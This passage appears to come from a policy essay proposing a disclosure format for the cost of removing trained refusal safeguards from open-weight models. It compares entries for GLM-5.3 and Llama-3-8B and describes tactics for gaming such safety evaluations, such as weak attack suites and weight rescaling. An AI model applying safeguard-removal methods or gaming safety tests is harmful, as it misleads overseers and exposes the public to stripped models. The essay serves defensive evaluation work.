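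The *Result with uncertainty* field gives the measured resources needed to remove the safeguards, with the spread between runs. If no attack met both thresholds, the developer should write "not reached after 3,000 GPU-hours" rather than "over 3,000 GPU-hours". The *Post-removal capability* field should include the testers' budget as well as the scores.

*Who measured* should state whether the testers work for the developer, a competitor or neither, and who chose the attacks. The last field, the *retest trigger*, follows a practice in cryptography. NIST advises organizations to plan for changes because algorithms may be broken or computing may become more powerful. Similarly, a published attack that needs less compute should prompt a new test. A fall in the price of computing would not require one, because the entry gives GPU-hours. The entry should also expire on a fixed date, even if nobody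 has reported a better attack. Six months seems a reasonable limit, given that outsiders overturned the claims for TAR within four. An expired entry can stay in the documentation if the developer labels it as expired.

### Two entries from published figures

The table fills in the entry for two models. The GLM-5.3 column is based on Vonk's summary, so details marked "blank" are missing from the summary but may appear in the full analysis by Fasano and colleagues. The Llama column is based on the TamperBench paper, and details marked "not in main text" may be in its appendices or code.

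| Field | GLM-5.3 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard tested | Trained refusal | Trained refusal |
| Attack suite and version | Refusal ablation; version blank | TamperBench, nine attacks |
| Date | Published September 29, 2026; date of runs blank | Published 2026; date of runs not in main text |
| Harmfulness threshold | Blank | None set; the search seeks the highest StrongREJECT score |
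| Utility constraint | Blank, though science scores did not drop | Loss of at most a tenth on MMLU-Pro |
| Search budget | Blank | 40 configurations for each of eight attacks, one for the ninth |
| Examples | None for training; number of prompts used to locate refusal blank | 1,350 in the basic harmful attack |
| GPU type and hours | Type blank; about 2,200 hours | Not in main text |
| Labour | Blank | Not in main text |
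| Result with uncertainty | Refusals fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%; reason for the range blank | Worst-case harmfulness 0.88, average over malicious attacks 0.85; margin of error not in main text |
| Post-removal capability | 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts; whether by the stripped copy blank | At least nine tenths of the original MMLU-Pro score; no test in a dangerous field in main text |
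| Who measured | Anthropic, a competitor of the developer | Researchers at the University of Waterloo, FAR.AI and elsewhere |
| Retest trigger | Blank | Not in main text |

The GLM-5.3 entry gives a cost but no agreed standard of success, and the Llama entry has a standard of success but no cost. Neither gives a removal cost in the full sense, and nobody could use them to decide which model is easier to strip. Most of the gaps look easy to fill. Anthropic could run StrongREJECT and MMLU-Pro on its stripped copy, and Hossain and colleagues could add up the GPU-hours each model took to reach a harmfulness of, say, 0.8.

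Some of the completed fields also need more detail. Vonk reports that the stripped GLM-5.3 complied in all 50 attempts at one scenario. If the true rate were 94%, this would still happen about one time in 20, so the entry should give the number of attempts along with the percentage. The 100% compliance rate and the refusal rate of 2% to 12% also come from different tests, and a reader who saw only one would get a somewhat different impression of how complete the removal was.

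The capability field is the easiest to misread. Z.ai's model card gives GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench. CAISI gives it 61.1%, compared with 100% for the best American model. Anthropic's result, 50 exploits in 410 attempts, is 12%. Vonk explains that CAISI counts the best of three attempts at each task and awards partial credit, while Anthropic counts only complete exploits. All three figures can be correct, but without the counting rule, one entry could make the model look five times as capable as another.

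### Gaming the entry

A developer can make an entry look reassuring by choosing weak attacks. The Booster defence looked strong against Hossain and colleagues' weakened attack, which allowed at most 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. Readers could spot this choice in the attack suite field if the developer had to name a public suite and version. The search budget might not reveal it, because Hossain and colleagues also tried 40 configurations of the weakened attack, and that count doesn't show how strong the attack was.

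A reference score would be harder to evade. The developer would run the same attacks on a well-known undefended model and record the score in the result field. Here the weakened attack brought the undefended Qwen3-8B to only 0.56, while the strongest kind of fine-tuning in the same paper brought it to 0.89. A reader could see that the attack was weak without knowing how it worked.

Developers can also tune a defence to the attacks in the suite. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, as a warning about safety evidence in general. The suite field would not reveal such tuning, because the suite may be excellent and the result accurate. The field for who measured can reveal it if outside testers add at least one attack that the developer did not know about and report its result separately. A large gap between results on the public and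 undisclosed attacks would suggest tuning, but it could also mean that the public attacks were poorly suited to the model, as with the Gemma model that resisted one class of edit but not another.

The undisclosed attack works as a check only until the testers publish it, so they would need a new one for each version of the suite. The search budget should also include the number of defended versions that the developer tried before release. A developer who tests 30 versions against the suite and publishes the best has tuned the defence to the suite, even without meaning to cheat.

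A subtler trick is to report steps on a slow parameterisation. Before release, a developer could rescale the weights in a way that leaves the model's outputs unchanged but slows training at the usual settings. The entry has no field for steps, but that alone doesn't solve the problem, because doubling the steps also roughly doubles the GPU-hours. If the search budget field lists one step size and no rescaled copies, the reader should assume that a faster attack may exist. Testers can prevent the trick by trying a range of step sizes on several rescaled copies and reporting the fewest GPU-hours that any successful attack needed.

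Developers can also game the entry's other fields in smaller ways. Running the attack on an older GPU raises the GPU-hours, by a factor of six for Llama 3 8B, but readers can spot this from the GPU type. McCaslin and colleagues warn that companies have compared their models with competitors' outdated scores, which readers can spot from the date. A developer can also leave awkward fields empty. The best response is probably STREAM's, which is to give no credit for missing information unless an independent body confirms having seen it.

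A developer may find a cheap attack during testing, leave it out of the search budget and report the next cheapest, and no field in the entry would reveal the omission. Because the weights are open, any outsider can look for the attack, but only one who finds it can show that the reported figure was too high. Even then, the developer can claim not to have known about it.
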